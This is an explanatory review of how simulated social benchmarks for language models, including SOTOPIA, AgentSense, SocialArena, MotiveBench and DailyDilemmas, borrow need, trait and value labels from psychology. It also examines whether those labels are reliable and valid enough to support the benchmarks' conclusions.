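# Psychological Trait and Value Labels in Simulated Social Tests of Language Models

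## What are needs, traits and values, and what makes a measure of them sound?

A simulated social benchmark is a test in which language models play characters in social situations and receive scores for what they say and do. One character may bargain with another over a used car, comfort them after a bereavement or try to keep a secret from them. Designers organise these tests with vocabulary from psychology, labelling situations by the human need at stake and characters by personality trait and moral value. They do this partly to show that the test covers social life evenly. Psychologists originally developed nearly all of this vocabulary to describe people.

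In an invented example, Dana has lent 800 dollars to her old friend Luis, her rent is due on Friday, and the two meet for coffee. Before the conversation starts, the designers fix this scenario, which consists of a setting, a relationship and a goal for each side. They tag it "safety" because Dana may lose her flat. Each model then receives a profile of the character it plays. Dana's profile lists high agreeableness, a concern for fairness and the value of benevolence. Luis's lists low conscientiousness, a concern for loyalty and the value of achievement.

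### Three uses of the same words

Designers and researchers use this vocabulary to describe a scenario, instruct an agent or measure a model. A descriptive tag, such as "safety" for Dana's predicament, is right if informed readers would agree with it. An instruction such as "high agreeableness" goes into a persona prompt, the text that tells a model to be a certain character, and it works if the model then behaves as an agreeable person would. When researchers measure a model, they usually assign no character because they want to know how agreeable the model itself is. The model must therefore have some stable tendency for the score to measure.

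A label can be useful for one purpose but not another. "Safety" may fit Dana's situation well without indicating how the model playing her should talk. "High agreeableness" may steer a model's tone effectively even if the model has no fixed level of agreeableness when it isn't assigned a character.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, makes a related distinction between using a model as a research tool and studying the model itself. When a model codes texts, accuracy and consistency may be enough. A claim that a model displays a trait needs evidence about what the score means, and a claim that a model simulates people also needs evidence that its responses match human ones. On this view, the standard of proof depends on the claim, so it makes little sense to ask whether a label is valid without specifying the claim it is meant to support.

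Most of the relevant labels come from seven schemes. SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which models pursue private social goals, uses several of these schemes in its character profiles, while AgentSense sorts characters' goals by need.

| Scheme | Categories | How its authors arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow's needs | physiological, safety, love and belonging, esteem, self-actualisation | theory, mainly from clinical experience |
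| Alderfer's needs (ERG) | existence, relatedness, growth | a regrouping of Maslow's needs, then employee questionnaires |
| Reiss's desires | power, independence, curiosity, acceptance, order, saving, honour, idealism, social contact, family, status, vengeance, romance, eating, physical activity, tranquillity | factor analysis of self-ratings |
| Big Five | openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | factor analysis of ratings on trait words |
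| Moral foundations | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | theory from anthropology and evolutionary psychology, then questionnaires |
| Schwartz values | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | theory, then surveys in many countries |
| Decision-making styles | rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant, spontaneous (one list among several) | earlier theory, then factor analysis of self-ratings |

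### Needs

In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) proposed five basic needs. Physiological needs include hunger and thirst. Safety means protection from danger and a predictable world. Love includes affection and a place in a group, esteem includes self-respect and the respect of others, and self-actualisation is the desire to fulfil one's potential. Maslow drew the theory most directly from clinical experience, said that sound data were seriously lacking, and offered it as a framework for future research.

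Maslow ordered the needs by what he called prepotency, meaning that a person deprived of two needs will want the more basic one. The person may not act on that want, because culture and circumstances also shape behaviour. The order has several kinds of exception, including people who put esteem before love and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. Several needs can also be partly satisfied at the same time. Maslow suggested, using figures he called arbitrary, that an average citizen might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualisation.

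Organisational psychologists ran many early tests of the order of needs before the 1980s. Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023), in *Winter is coming*, report that most found only marginal support for it. These studies often measured how satisfied employees were or how strongly they felt each need at work, which is a narrow setting for a theory that begins with physical needs such as hunger. Rauschenberger (1978), in *The Development and Test of a Markov Chain Model*, concluded that research could not substantiate the idea of a need hierarchy.

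Research on well-being gives a more mixed picture of Maslow's hierarchy. The psychologist Ed Diener, who helped lead an international study of needs and happiness, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow was "largely correct" in that people whose needs are met are happier across cultures. But Diener added that people can report good relationships and self-actualisation while their basic and safety needs remain partly unmet. This contradicts the strict sequence of needs taught in textbooks more than it does Maslow's 1943 paper. In *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023) also interpret their results as supporting the hierarchy. Satisfaction with money, health, family, friends, work and leisure all predicted life satisfaction among individuals in the World Values Survey, but only financial satisfaction predicted it among nations.

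Other studies have ranked belonging first. In *Change in Maslow's hierarchy of basic needs*, a study of 38,560 Mexicans, love and belonging explained more of life satisfaction than any other need. Participants in *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs* rated belonging the most important need, physiological needs second and self-actualisation last. Neither result is a good test of prepotency. Where few people starve, hunger cannot explain much of the variation in happiness, and Maslow held that a need stops motivating people once it is satisfied.

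Bauer and colleagues came closer to testing the conditional claim by describing people who actually lacked something. They asked 100 participants in an online study how much each of four people needed firewood: to survive the winter, to avoid feeling cold, to join in community life or to heat an art studio. The ratings formed a clear hierarchy. But these were impartial observers' judgements of what others need, so they don't show what drives a person's own behaviour.

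One problem may be that nobody can properly test the strict sequence of needs. *Why are you still talking about Maslow?* (Remedios, 2025) makes this point about hunger and safety. It also argues that the hierarchy now belongs to the history of motivation research, because later theories give a central place to needs Maslow never named, such as competence. Remedios attributes to Maslow the rule that one need must be satisfied before the next can motivate, but Maslow's own text is less strict. Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023) says the theory's popularity is inversely related to its empirical support. Some researchers would rather repair the theory, and *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* keeps its basic structure and extends it, drawing on evolutionary biology.

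For a benchmark, the order of the needs matters less than the list. A designer who tags one scenario "safety" and another "esteem" must have distinct, recognisable categories, but doesn't have to believe that one comes before the other. The later criticism is less awkward for such tags than a passage in Maslow's own paper, where he wrote that several or all of the basic needs usually determine a behaviour at once, and that an analyst could in theory find all five in a single act. Dana, for example, wants her rent money, but she also wants to keep a friend and not to look like a fool. A tag that names one need records which of these the labeller thought most important.

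Clayton Alderfer, an organisational psychologist, reduced Maslow's five needs to three in 1969 and compared the two theories using questionnaires from bank employees. Existence covers material and bodily needs, relatedness covers relations with other people, and growth covers the development of one's abilities. Alderfer also made the order of needs less strict. In his theory, people can pursue several needs at once, and someone whose growth is blocked may want closer relationships or more pay instead. According to a course text from Penn State World Campus, research has favoured Alderfer's theory over Maslow's, but the evidence is "far from strong".

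Secondary accounts of ERG theory disagree about where esteem belongs. Bauer and colleagues place it roughly under relatedness, whereas a textbook from CUNY Pressbooks places it under growth. Alderfer had split it, counting the respect of others as relatedness and a person's own sense of worth as growth. Maslow had made much the same division, between a desire for reputation and a desire for strength and achievement. Two labellers using ERG theory can therefore tag the same scenario differently without either of them misreading it. If Dana's real goal is for Luis to stop treating her as a pushover, a labeller who follows Bauer and colleagues will tag it relatedness, and one who follows the textbook will tag it growth.

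Steven Reiss, a psychologist at Ohio State University, started from ratings instead. Reiss and Susan Havercamp asked people how far they agreed with statements about what they want, then looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. They reported fifteen such groups in 1998, and Reiss later added saving as a sixteenth. Reiss does not rank the desires. According to Reiss, nearly everyone has all sixteen, and people differ in how strongly they feel each. Much of the supporting research comes from Reiss and close collaborators, and the questionnaire is a commercial product, so the scheme has had less independent scrutiny than the Big Five. Most short scenarios also give too little detail to tell the sixteen desires apart. The unpaid loan, for example, could be about saving, honour, social contact or tranquillity. Maslow had similarly warned that a list of physiological needs can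 be almost any length, depending on how specific one chooses to be.

### Traits

A need is something a person lacks or seeks, and a trait is a fairly steady way in which people differ. The Big Five traits are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and order), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress).

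They came out of dictionaries. From the 1930s psychologists collected thousands of English words for personal characteristics, on the reasoning that speakers of a language will have coined words for the differences that matter to them. Researchers then cut the lists down, had people rate themselves or their acquaintances on each word, and applied factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated answers by a few underlying dimensions. In its basic form it treats a person's answer to item *i* as

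x_i = λ_i1·f_1 + λ_i2·f_2 + … + λ_ik·f_k + e_i

where each *f* is the person's position on an unobserved dimension, each *λ* (a "loading") is the strength of the item's link to that dimension, and *e* is whatever remains. If "kind", "trusting" and "cooperative" all load on one dimension and hardly at all on the rest, the analyst has grounds for treating them as one trait and has to think of a name for it. The computation finds the clusters, and the names come from people. Study after study of English words arrived at about five.

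Questionnaires followed, and *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological tests applied to language models, describes the two that appear most often in this literature. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score for a trait is the average of its items. The IPIP-NEO, a free alternative, began with 300 items and now has versions of 120 and 60.

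Of the seven schemes, the five-factor model has the strongest support from research on people. Its questionnaires give stable scores, people's ratings of themselves agree moderately with other people's ratings of them, and versions of the five factors have appeared in many languages. But in 2013 Michael Gurven and colleagues failed to find the five factors among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, which a designer writing about unpaid debts might well want.

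The link between a broad trait and any single act is modest. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that correlations between trait questionnaires and behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceed about 0.30, which means that the trait accounts for some 9% of the variation in what people do. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are simply noisy, and that behaviour averaged over many occasions is far more consistent. The arithmetic supports Epstein. If one act correlates *r* with a trait, and acts correlate *ρ* with each other, then the average of *n* acts correlates

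r·√( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

with the trait. Take 0.30 for *r* and, for illustration, 0.15 for *ρ*. The average of ten acts then correlates about 0.62 with the trait. Mischel and Epstein can both be right: if Dana were a real person, her agreeableness would be a poor guide to whether she presses Luis on Friday and a decent guide to how she treats her friends over a year. It follows that one conversation in which an "agreeable" agent refuses to compromise is weak evidence that the label has failed, because agreeable people sometimes refuse too.

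### Moral concerns, values and decision styles

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s. They compared anthropologists' accounts of morality in different cultures with ideas about which concerns would have helped human ancestors live in groups, and proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which came later, has 30 scored items. Respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to judging right and wrong, and how much they agree with moral statements.

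The theory is meant to describe universal concerns, so its questionnaire should work the same way everywhere, but the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. In 2019 Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz reported that the five-factor structure was stable across Western and non-Western samples. A year later Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested it in 27 countries and found that it fitted poorly. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, based on data from 25 populations, that splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they have earned).

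That revision matters for anyone who writes profiles, because the older label can be read in two ways. Dana's "concern for fairness" could lead a model to suggest that the two friends share the hardship equally, or to insist that Luis repay exactly what he owes. A scorer who has one reading in mind may mark down an agent that acted on the other.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, published in its standard form in 1992, concerns broad aims that people treat as guiding principles. Schwartz reasoned that every society must deal with bodily needs, social coordination and the survival of groups, and derived ten values from these requirements. Respondents in 20 countries then rated the importance of several dozen specific values. A scaling method mapped these items so that those the same people tended to favour lay close together. The ten values formed a circle, with compatible aims side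 by side and conflicting aims opposite each other. Achievement and power, for example, lie opposite benevolence and universalism.

Later surveys in dozens of countries have broadly reproduced the circle, though the borders between neighbouring values are less distinct. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues redrew it with nineteen narrower values. The circle is useful for character design because, unlike a plain list of ten values, it shows which combinations are rare in people. Few people hold power and universalism as their two highest values, for example, and a designer who pairs values at random will produce many characters with such unusual combinations.

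Decision-making styles are the least settled of the schemes. Susanne Scott and Reginald Bruce published a questionnaire in 1995 that distinguishes rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous styles. Katherine Hamilton and colleagues published one in 2016 with two scales, rational and intuitive. An older tradition in management research uses four types: directive, analytical, conceptual and behavioural. The word "intuitive" in Luis's profile therefore means little until the profile's author says which scheme it comes from.

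### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the circumstances that should not matter change. Lin distinguishes three forms that researchers can check by giving a test to a person or a model. With an agreeableness questionnaire they look like this:

- Internal consistency: people who agree that they are considerate also tend to agree that they are forgiving.
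- Test-retest reliability: a person who scores high in March scores high again in May.
- Parallel-forms reliability: rewording "I am kind to others" as "I treat other people kindly" leaves the score about where it was.

When human readers assign labels, researchers also need to check that the raters agree. If one reader calls Dana's part in a transcript agreeable and another calls it cold, the label is unreliable, even if both read carefully.

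Validity concerns what the score means. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Several narrower kinds of evidence feed into it:

- Content validity: an agreeableness questionnaire covers trust and forgiveness as well as politeness.
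- Convergent validity: its scores rise with scores on other agreeableness tests, and with friends' ratings of the same person.
- Discriminant validity: its scores do not simply track extraversion, or the wish to make a good impression.
- Predictive validity: people who score high later turn out to help their colleagues more often.

Bean and colleagues also mention face validity, which means only that a test looks right. It is the easiest kind of evidence to get and the easiest to mistake for the other kinds.

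A measure can be reliable without being valid. A questionnaire labelled as a test of agreeableness may give the same results every month but actually measure good manners. A measure is rarely valid without being reliable, because noise weakens every correlation that could support an interpretation. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. A weak link between a trait score and behaviour may therefore mean that the trait has little influence, or that the researcher measured the trait or the behaviour badly.

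Benchmark designers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas. 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, including coding and mathematics, where the target is usually easier to define than a need or a value.

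Psychologists treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, and Lin applies this to language models, writing that "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean". Decades of research on human agreeableness support an interpretation of human scores, but not necessarily of a model's. Lin also cites Denny Borsboom and colleagues' stricter condition that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and differences in it cause differences in the score. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have either.

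How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. The human research carries over most easily when they describe characters, because Dana and Luis are imaginary people and human readers can judge whether a label suits them. When the labels are instructions to a model, researchers can compare its performance with what is known about how agreeable people tend to behave. When the labels are used to measure the model itself, the human research provides a questionnaire and some hypotheses, but researchers have to validate the measure again from the start.

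## How do benchmarks sort social scenarios by human needs?

Researchers were labeling fictional characters with Maslow's needs several years before language models could play such characters well. In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) had annotators record, line by line, what the characters wanted and felt in some 15,000 short everyday stories. When a woman sits down on a couch and instantly falls asleep, for example, her need is labeled physiological and her narrower motive is labeled rest. The researchers then tested whether programs could predict these labels from the text. Benchmark designers have since used the same kind of label to sort goals, generate scenes and break down scores.

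The 2018 scheme has two levels. At the top are Maslow's five needs, with safety renamed "stability" and self-actualisation renamed "spiritual growth". Below them are 19 narrower motives adapted from Reiss:

- physiological needs: food, rest
- stability: health, savings, order, safety
- love and belonging: romance, belonging, family, social contact
- esteem: competition, honour, approval, power, status
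- spiritual growth: curiosity, serenity, idealism, independence

Rashkin and colleagues nested one theory inside the other because they wanted Reiss's finer distinctions (food and rest, for example, are very different motives) but thought that so many abstract concepts might overwhelm annotators. With the nested scheme, an annotator could pick one of five needs and then choose from a short list of motives.

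Neither Maslow nor Reiss proposed this arrangement. The 2018 list also renames some of Reiss's sixteen desires (eating becomes food, for example) and has no obvious counterpart to vengeance. Some placements are debatable, such as independence under spiritual growth, since Maslow listed it with esteem. This matters little for a labelling aid, but later designers inherited the structure.

In the 2018 data, a line could be labeled with several needs at once, but later benchmarks mostly did not allow this. *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs* (2019), which tried to predict the 2018 labels using a database of everyday knowledge, kept every category that at least two annotators had chosen. Allowing several labels fits Maslow's view that several needs usually lie behind one act.

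### Labelling material that already exists

AgentSense takes its scenarios from film and television. Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSense*, collected scripts for nine titles and gave most of the construction work to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year:

1. GPT-4o cuts the scripts into scenes and the scenes into scenarios, and writes a background for each scenario so that it makes sense on its own.
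2. It extracts each character's social goals, one sentence per goal, and then rewrites or deletes any that nobody could judge from the conversation.
3. It looks for private information, meaning facts that only one character knows, and writes multiple-choice questions to test whether the others have worked them out.
4. It changes telltale places and removes the original characters, which leaves a scenario template with empty slots.
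5. It fills the slots with invented people who suit the story, so that a middle school doesn't acquire two fifty-year-old pupils.

This produced 245 templates. With five casts for each, the benchmark has 1,225 scenarios.

Mou and colleagues chose this bottom-up method because they thought designers who invent scenarios by hand keep returning to a few common situations, such as persuasion and collaboration. However, television also repeats certain situations, and more than half of the 1,300 scenes they used came from two sitcoms, *Friends* and *Derry Girls*.

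During a test, each model receives a character's profile, goals and secrets, and the characters talk for up to 15 turns. Afterwards the agent itself, the other agents and three outside models say whether it achieved each goal. The main score follows the majority of the outside models. Mou and colleagues also sort the goals into eight types, and they assign each type to one of Alderfer's three needs:

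| Alderfer's need | Maslow's nearest needs, according to AgentSense | Goal types |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | physiological needs, safety | information acquisition, information provision |
| Relatedness | social needs | relationship building, relationship maintenance, identity recognition |
| Growth | respect, self-actualisation | cooperation, competition, conflict resolution |

Judging by the instructions to GPT-4o, "identity recognition" seems to mean identifying with a group. GPT-4o's prompt for extracting goals already lists seven typical categories, which become the eight types once "exchange information" is split in two. GPT-4o was therefore looking for these kinds of goals from the start, which makes it less clear that the labels came after the scenarios.

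In the second step, GPT-4o is prompted to rewrite or remove physical actions, along with goals that are too abstract ("navigate professional challenges") or too subjective ("maintain dignity"). Removing subjective goals is sensible, because a judge can't easily tell from a transcript whether someone has kept their dignity. But dignity is close to what Maslow meant by esteem, and many existence needs call for physical action, so these edits may remove goals that represent those needs well. Graduate students later checked whether the surviving goals were achievable and clear, but not whether each goal belonged to the need it was listed under in the table.

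*DAILYDILEMMAS* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) also adds the theory afterwards, but it labels values instead of goals. The tested model reads a dilemma and chooses one of two actions, without playing a character. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas from short descriptions of everyday behaviour. For example, it turned eating food one doesn't like into a dilemma in which a guest must either eat a dinner that a friend worked hard on or be honest about disliking it.

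GPT-4 then described how each choice might go wrong, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for each of them. For example, eating the dish involves respect for the friend's effort, and refusing it involves honesty. Chiu and colleagues kept the 301 values that came up often enough across more than 50,000 dilemmas, and sampled 1,360 of the dilemmas, 80 from each of 17 topics. They mapped the values onto five frameworks: the World Values Survey's cultural scales, moral foundations, Maslow's needs, Aristotle's virtues and Plutchik's emotions.

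The values were spread very unevenly over Maslow's needs. More than 40% related to self-esteem, followed by safety and by love and belonging, and few related to needs at either end of the hierarchy. Chiu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may focus on the middle levels. That may be right, but the seed behaviours and the mapping from values to needs also affect the totals.

### Writing scenes to fit the labels

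SocialArena works in the opposite direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, first define what a social scene consists of and then have a language model write scenes to that specification. Their framework, U-TRIMF, takes its name from the initials of six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | What the choice determines |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | real-world, user-centred | whether the model plays someone in a realistic scene or serves a human user who takes part in the story |
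| Topological relation | pair, group | whether two people interact or more |
| Relational model | communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching, market pricing, none | whether the characters deal with each other like family, boss and employee, classmates, buyer and seller, or strangers |
| Interest structure | zero-sum, negative-sum, positive-sum | whether one side's gain is the other's loss, conflict costs both sides, or both can gain |
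| Motivational type | physiological, safety, belonging, esteem, self-actualisation | which of Maslow's needs is at stake |
| Formality | informal, formal | whether the scene is more like a late-night talk or a board meeting |

The relational models come from the anthropologist Alan Fiske, and the interest structures come from game theory. Wang and colleagues cite Wikipedia's article on Maslow for the needs. In these terms, Dana and Luis's meeting over the unpaid loan is a real-world, informal scene between two equals. Their interests in the 800 dollars are zero-sum, and the need involved is safety.

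For every scene, Wang and colleagues draw one option from each dimension, with equal chances, and give the combination to Qwen3, a model from Alibaba. The prompt explains each need with examples: eating when hungry and seeking medical care for physiological needs, buying insurance for safety, confiding in someone after a breakup for belonging, running for a position for esteem, and writing a memoir for self-actualisation. Qwen3 also receives ten keywords from a book chapter, because without them it tends to repeat the most typical example of a category. It returns a short plot, a description of the scene and an opening dialogue that stops where the tested model has to speak.

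Automatic rules and human reviewers then remove unsuitable scenes. The rules exclude serious illness, mortal danger and bankruptcy, except in some scenes where one character supports another, so the more severe threats to physiological needs and safety are mostly absent. Realistic scenes must also have emotional weight and call for an immediate response. Rejected examples include coworkers debating where to order lunch and a character pondering life goals after a health check-up. The first involves food, and the second comes close to self-actualisation. As in AgentSense, rules that make scenes safer or easier to score affect the top and bottom of Maslow's hierarchy most.

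The reviewers judge whether a scene is plausible, fair to both sides and open enough for role-play, but not whether it still expresses the need Qwen3 was told to use. In one published scene, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, Jamie's department is being reorganised, and Alex isn't sure whether to talk about work. A reader could reasonably tag this as "belonging", because both value the friendship, or as "esteem", because Alex's success makes Jamie re-examine his own position. Job security would also justify "safety".

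Labelling scenes before they are written leads to different errors than labelling them afterwards. If someone mislabels a scene from *Friends*, another reader can check the scene and correct the label. If Qwen3 receives the label "esteem" but writes a scene about friendship, the scene keeps the "esteem" label, so a tally of scenes by need counts the instructions Qwen3 received. However, labelling first lets designers request as many scenes about physiological needs as they like, whereas anyone who starts from sitcoms is limited to what the scriptwriters wrote.

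*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods. It nests Reiss's sixteen desires inside Maslow's five needs, following the 2018 story annotations. Half of its 200 scenarios start from one-line descriptions of invented people, such as an astrophysicist who studies dark matter, and language models use the list of needs to give these people situations and motives. The other half start from Amazon reviews and blog posts, which language models filter for signs of a need. For example, buying a phone to keep in touch with family counts as a social need, and choosing one with a long battery life for travel counts as a safety need.

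Each scenario comes with three multiple-choice questions, for 600 in all. One describes what a character did and asks why, another gives the motive and asks what the character will do, and the third asks for both the motive and the action. Language models drafted and criticised the questions, and Yong and colleagues corrected them by hand. Fifteen annotators then mostly agreed with the intended answers, but they did not judge the need labels.

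Those labels can be as debatable as SocialArena's. One esteem scenario concerns Suresh, a football blogger whose team has lost after a disputed penalty. Despite threats from rival fans, he spends hours writing a post that criticises the referee's decision. He may want recognition, but he may also be acting out of attachment to his team or a wish to correct an injustice.

### What designers concluded from the labels

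SocialArena uses Maslow's levels of need only to vary its scenes. Human annotators compare two models' replies to the same scene, and Wang and colleagues rank the models overall and by context, such as family or conflict, but not by need. No conclusion about the models yet depends on the need labels, so a few scenes labeled with the wrong need would do little harm.

MotiveBench does break its scores down by need. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers all three questions correctly. These are the results for ten models, all of them now several generations old:

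| Need | Average of ten models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| Safety | 77.0 | 83.2 |
| Love and belonging | 68.3 | 77.3 |
| Esteem | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| Self-actualisation | 76.5 | 82.8 |

Yong and colleagues conclude that language models have particular difficulty with love and belonging. They suggest that texts often leave these motives unstated, and that models can imitate sympathetic language without working out what caused a feeling.

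All ten models scored lower on love and belonging and on esteem than on any of the other three levels. The order of these two is less certain. Love and belonging has the lowest average, but esteem is only 1.8 points higher and was the lowest level for three of the ten models. If the 200 scenarios are spread evenly, each level has about forty and a single scenario is worth 2.5 points, so the order could depend on one scenario.

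That pattern may come from the motives themselves, which involve other people's affection or respect, or the questions at those two levels may happen to be harder. Yong and colleagues balanced easy, medium and difficult questions across the whole benchmark, but not necessarily within each need. Agreement among ten models doesn't show which explanation is right, since they all answered the same questions.

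The result also seems inconsistent with AgentSense, where relationship goals were among those that models achieved most often. The two benchmarks tested some of the same models, including GPT-4o, so a difference between model generations doesn't explain this. But the tasks are different. In MotiveBench, a model has to infer why Harry, who is lonely in a new city, invites a bartender to a wedding. In AgentSense, it might play Harry and have to get along with the bartender. "Love and belonging" would be a fair label for both tasks, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

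DailyDilemmas uses the labels to describe what models prefer. For each dilemma, Chiu and colleagues count the values attached to the action a model chose and subtract those attached to the action it rejected. They adjust for how common each kind of value is. All six models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, tended to neglect safety in favour of other needs. GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B leaned more towards self-esteem and towards love and belonging than the Claude and Mixtral models did.

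A negative score for safety could come from a model that is careless about danger, or from one that often accepts a personal risk for someone else's sake. In one dilemma, an employee with a stable job at a pharmaceutical company learns that it is hiding a drug's harmful side effects and must decide whether to expose it. Chiu and colleagues define safety to include both health and employment, so either choice protects some form of safety. A model that chooses to speak out gives up one person's job security to protect many people's health. The model's safety score then depends on which values GPT-4 happened to list for each person.

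### Do models struggle with growth needs?

AgentSense draws the most ambitious conclusion, stating in its abstract that language models struggle with complex social scenarios, "especially high-level growth needs". Some models struggled much more than others. By the judges' majority vote, GPT-4o achieved 88% of its goals, while Llama-2-13b, the weakest model, achieved 31%.

The results by goal type don't fit the claim well. Models were most successful when their characters wanted to cooperate or to build and maintain a relationship. They had the most trouble when characters had to compete or settle a conflict, and in those cases they often thought they had done better than they had. Mou and colleagues count cooperation as a growth goal, so one of the three growth types was among the easiest in the benchmark.

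Whether the growth category looks difficult depends on which scenarios are assigned to it, and those assignments are debatable. Competition could be classed as growth because Mou and colleagues include the need for respect there, and winning often brings respect. The 2018 scheme also put competition under esteem. However, Alderfer's definitions suggest other categories. In Alderfer's account, one person's gain in existence needs is another's loss when resources are limited, which fits two people competing for the same flat. Relatedness needs depend on sharing and mutual exchange, which sounds like cooperation. Alderfer also considered the open expression of anger part of a close relationship, so two friends who settle a quarrel would be meeting a relatedness need.

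Information has an even looser connection with existence needs. In one of AgentSense's published conversations, an FBI agent at an art exhibition wants another guest's insight into an investigation. In another, a man asks a fortune-teller about his romantic future. Both goals look like information acquisition, which the mapping would put in the same category as the need for food and shelter.

Some information does protect people. Dana needs to know when Luis will pay because her rent is due. Maslow wrote that people seek knowledge partly to feel safe and partly to express self-actualisation, which would divide information between existence and growth. The 2018 scheme placed curiosity under spiritual growth. The category "information acquisition" leaves out a question's purpose, which determines the need it serves.

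The same problem affects the other types, because they describe what people do in a conversation more than why they do it. Suppose Dana needs Luis to repay her so she can pay her rent. If her goal is to find out when he will repay her, it is information acquisition and counts as an existence need. If her goal is to settle their disagreement about the loan, it is conflict resolution and counts as a growth need, even though she needs the money just as much.

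Mou and colleagues say their scenarios cover goals from existence to growth, but the only existence goals are the two information types. If those were moved to another category and nothing replaced them, the benchmark would have no existence goals.

A calculation with invented scores shows how much can change. Suppose a model achieves 90% of its goals in relationship building, relationship maintenance and cooperation, 84% in identity recognition and the two information types, and 72% in competition and conflict resolution. This roughly follows the order that Mou and colleagues report. An alternative mapping could put competition under existence and information acquisition under growth, with everything else under relatedness. If every goal type has equal weight, the averages are:

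| Mapping | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSense | 84% | 88% | 78% |
| Alternative | 72% | 85% | 84% |

A researcher using the first mapping would report that the model struggles with growth needs. Using the second mapping on the same conversations, the researcher would report that the model struggles with existence needs and has no special trouble with growth. The second mapping isn't clearly better, and a growth category that contains only requests for information is rather strange. But if a defensible change in the labels can reverse the finding, it is weak evidence of how the model handles growth needs.

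A simpler explanation is that goals are harder to achieve when someone is working against them. Cooperating characters want much the same outcome, while competing characters each want to win. If two people want the same promotion, at least one must fail, however skilful both are. This explanation fits both the good results for cooperation and the poor results for competition and conflict resolution, but the growth explanation does not fit both.

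The judging could contribute too. Mou and colleagues tested three outside judge models on 584 questions about goals, and the models matched the human verdicts 74% to 82% of the time. These figures combine all goals, so the judges may still be less accurate about arguments than about friendly conversations.

The eight goal types remain useful without the three needs above them. For example, goals generally became harder to achieve as more characters took part, but scenarios with five characters scored higher than those with four. Mou and colleagues explain that most of the five-character scenarios have easy goals, such as a casual chat among friends. Labels like "competition" and "casual chat" help explain a task's difficulty, and a reader can check them against the transcript.

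SocialArena's framework would allow a better test of the claim about growth because it treats need and conflict of interest as separate dimensions. Researchers could compare self-actualisation scenes in which both sides can gain with those in which only one can, then do the same for safety scenes. If models did badly in zero-sum scenes whatever the need, conflict of interest would be the better explanation. The claim about growth would be supported if models did badly in self-actualisation scenes even when both sides could gain.

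## How are simulated characters given personalities and values?

Designers usually choose the psychological categories and then prompt a language model to generate characters who fit them. This makes it easy to produce hundreds of characters, but the model's output determines which traits, values and occupations go together. SOTOPIA is an early example with a well-documented method.

### How SOTOPIA builds a character

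*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds each task from a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100. The seller hopes to get $90, and the buyer hopes to pay $80. The characters alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn a model can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. GPT-4 then scores each character on seven dimensions, such as whether it achieved its goal and kept its secrets. Believability, another of the seven, depends partly on whether the character behaved in line with its profile.

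The benchmark has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Five pairs of characters play each scenario, which makes 450 tasks.

To create the characters, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a list of fictional people. GPT-4 could make up names, ages and occupations, but it had to choose psychological attributes from fixed lists: the Big Five traits, the five moral foundations, the ten Schwartz values and the four decision-making styles from management research. In a second prompt, they asked for a secret and for something other people know about the character. They corrected unrealistic or contradictory details in a small proportion of the profiles by hand. The final cast has 20 men, 18 women and 2 non-binary people, aged 21 to 63.

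In this format, Dana might be a 34-year-old dental receptionist with the labels "agreeableness", "fairness", "benevolence" and "analytical". Her public information could be that she organises the street's summer party, and her secret could be that she has already borrowed from her sister to pay last month's rent.

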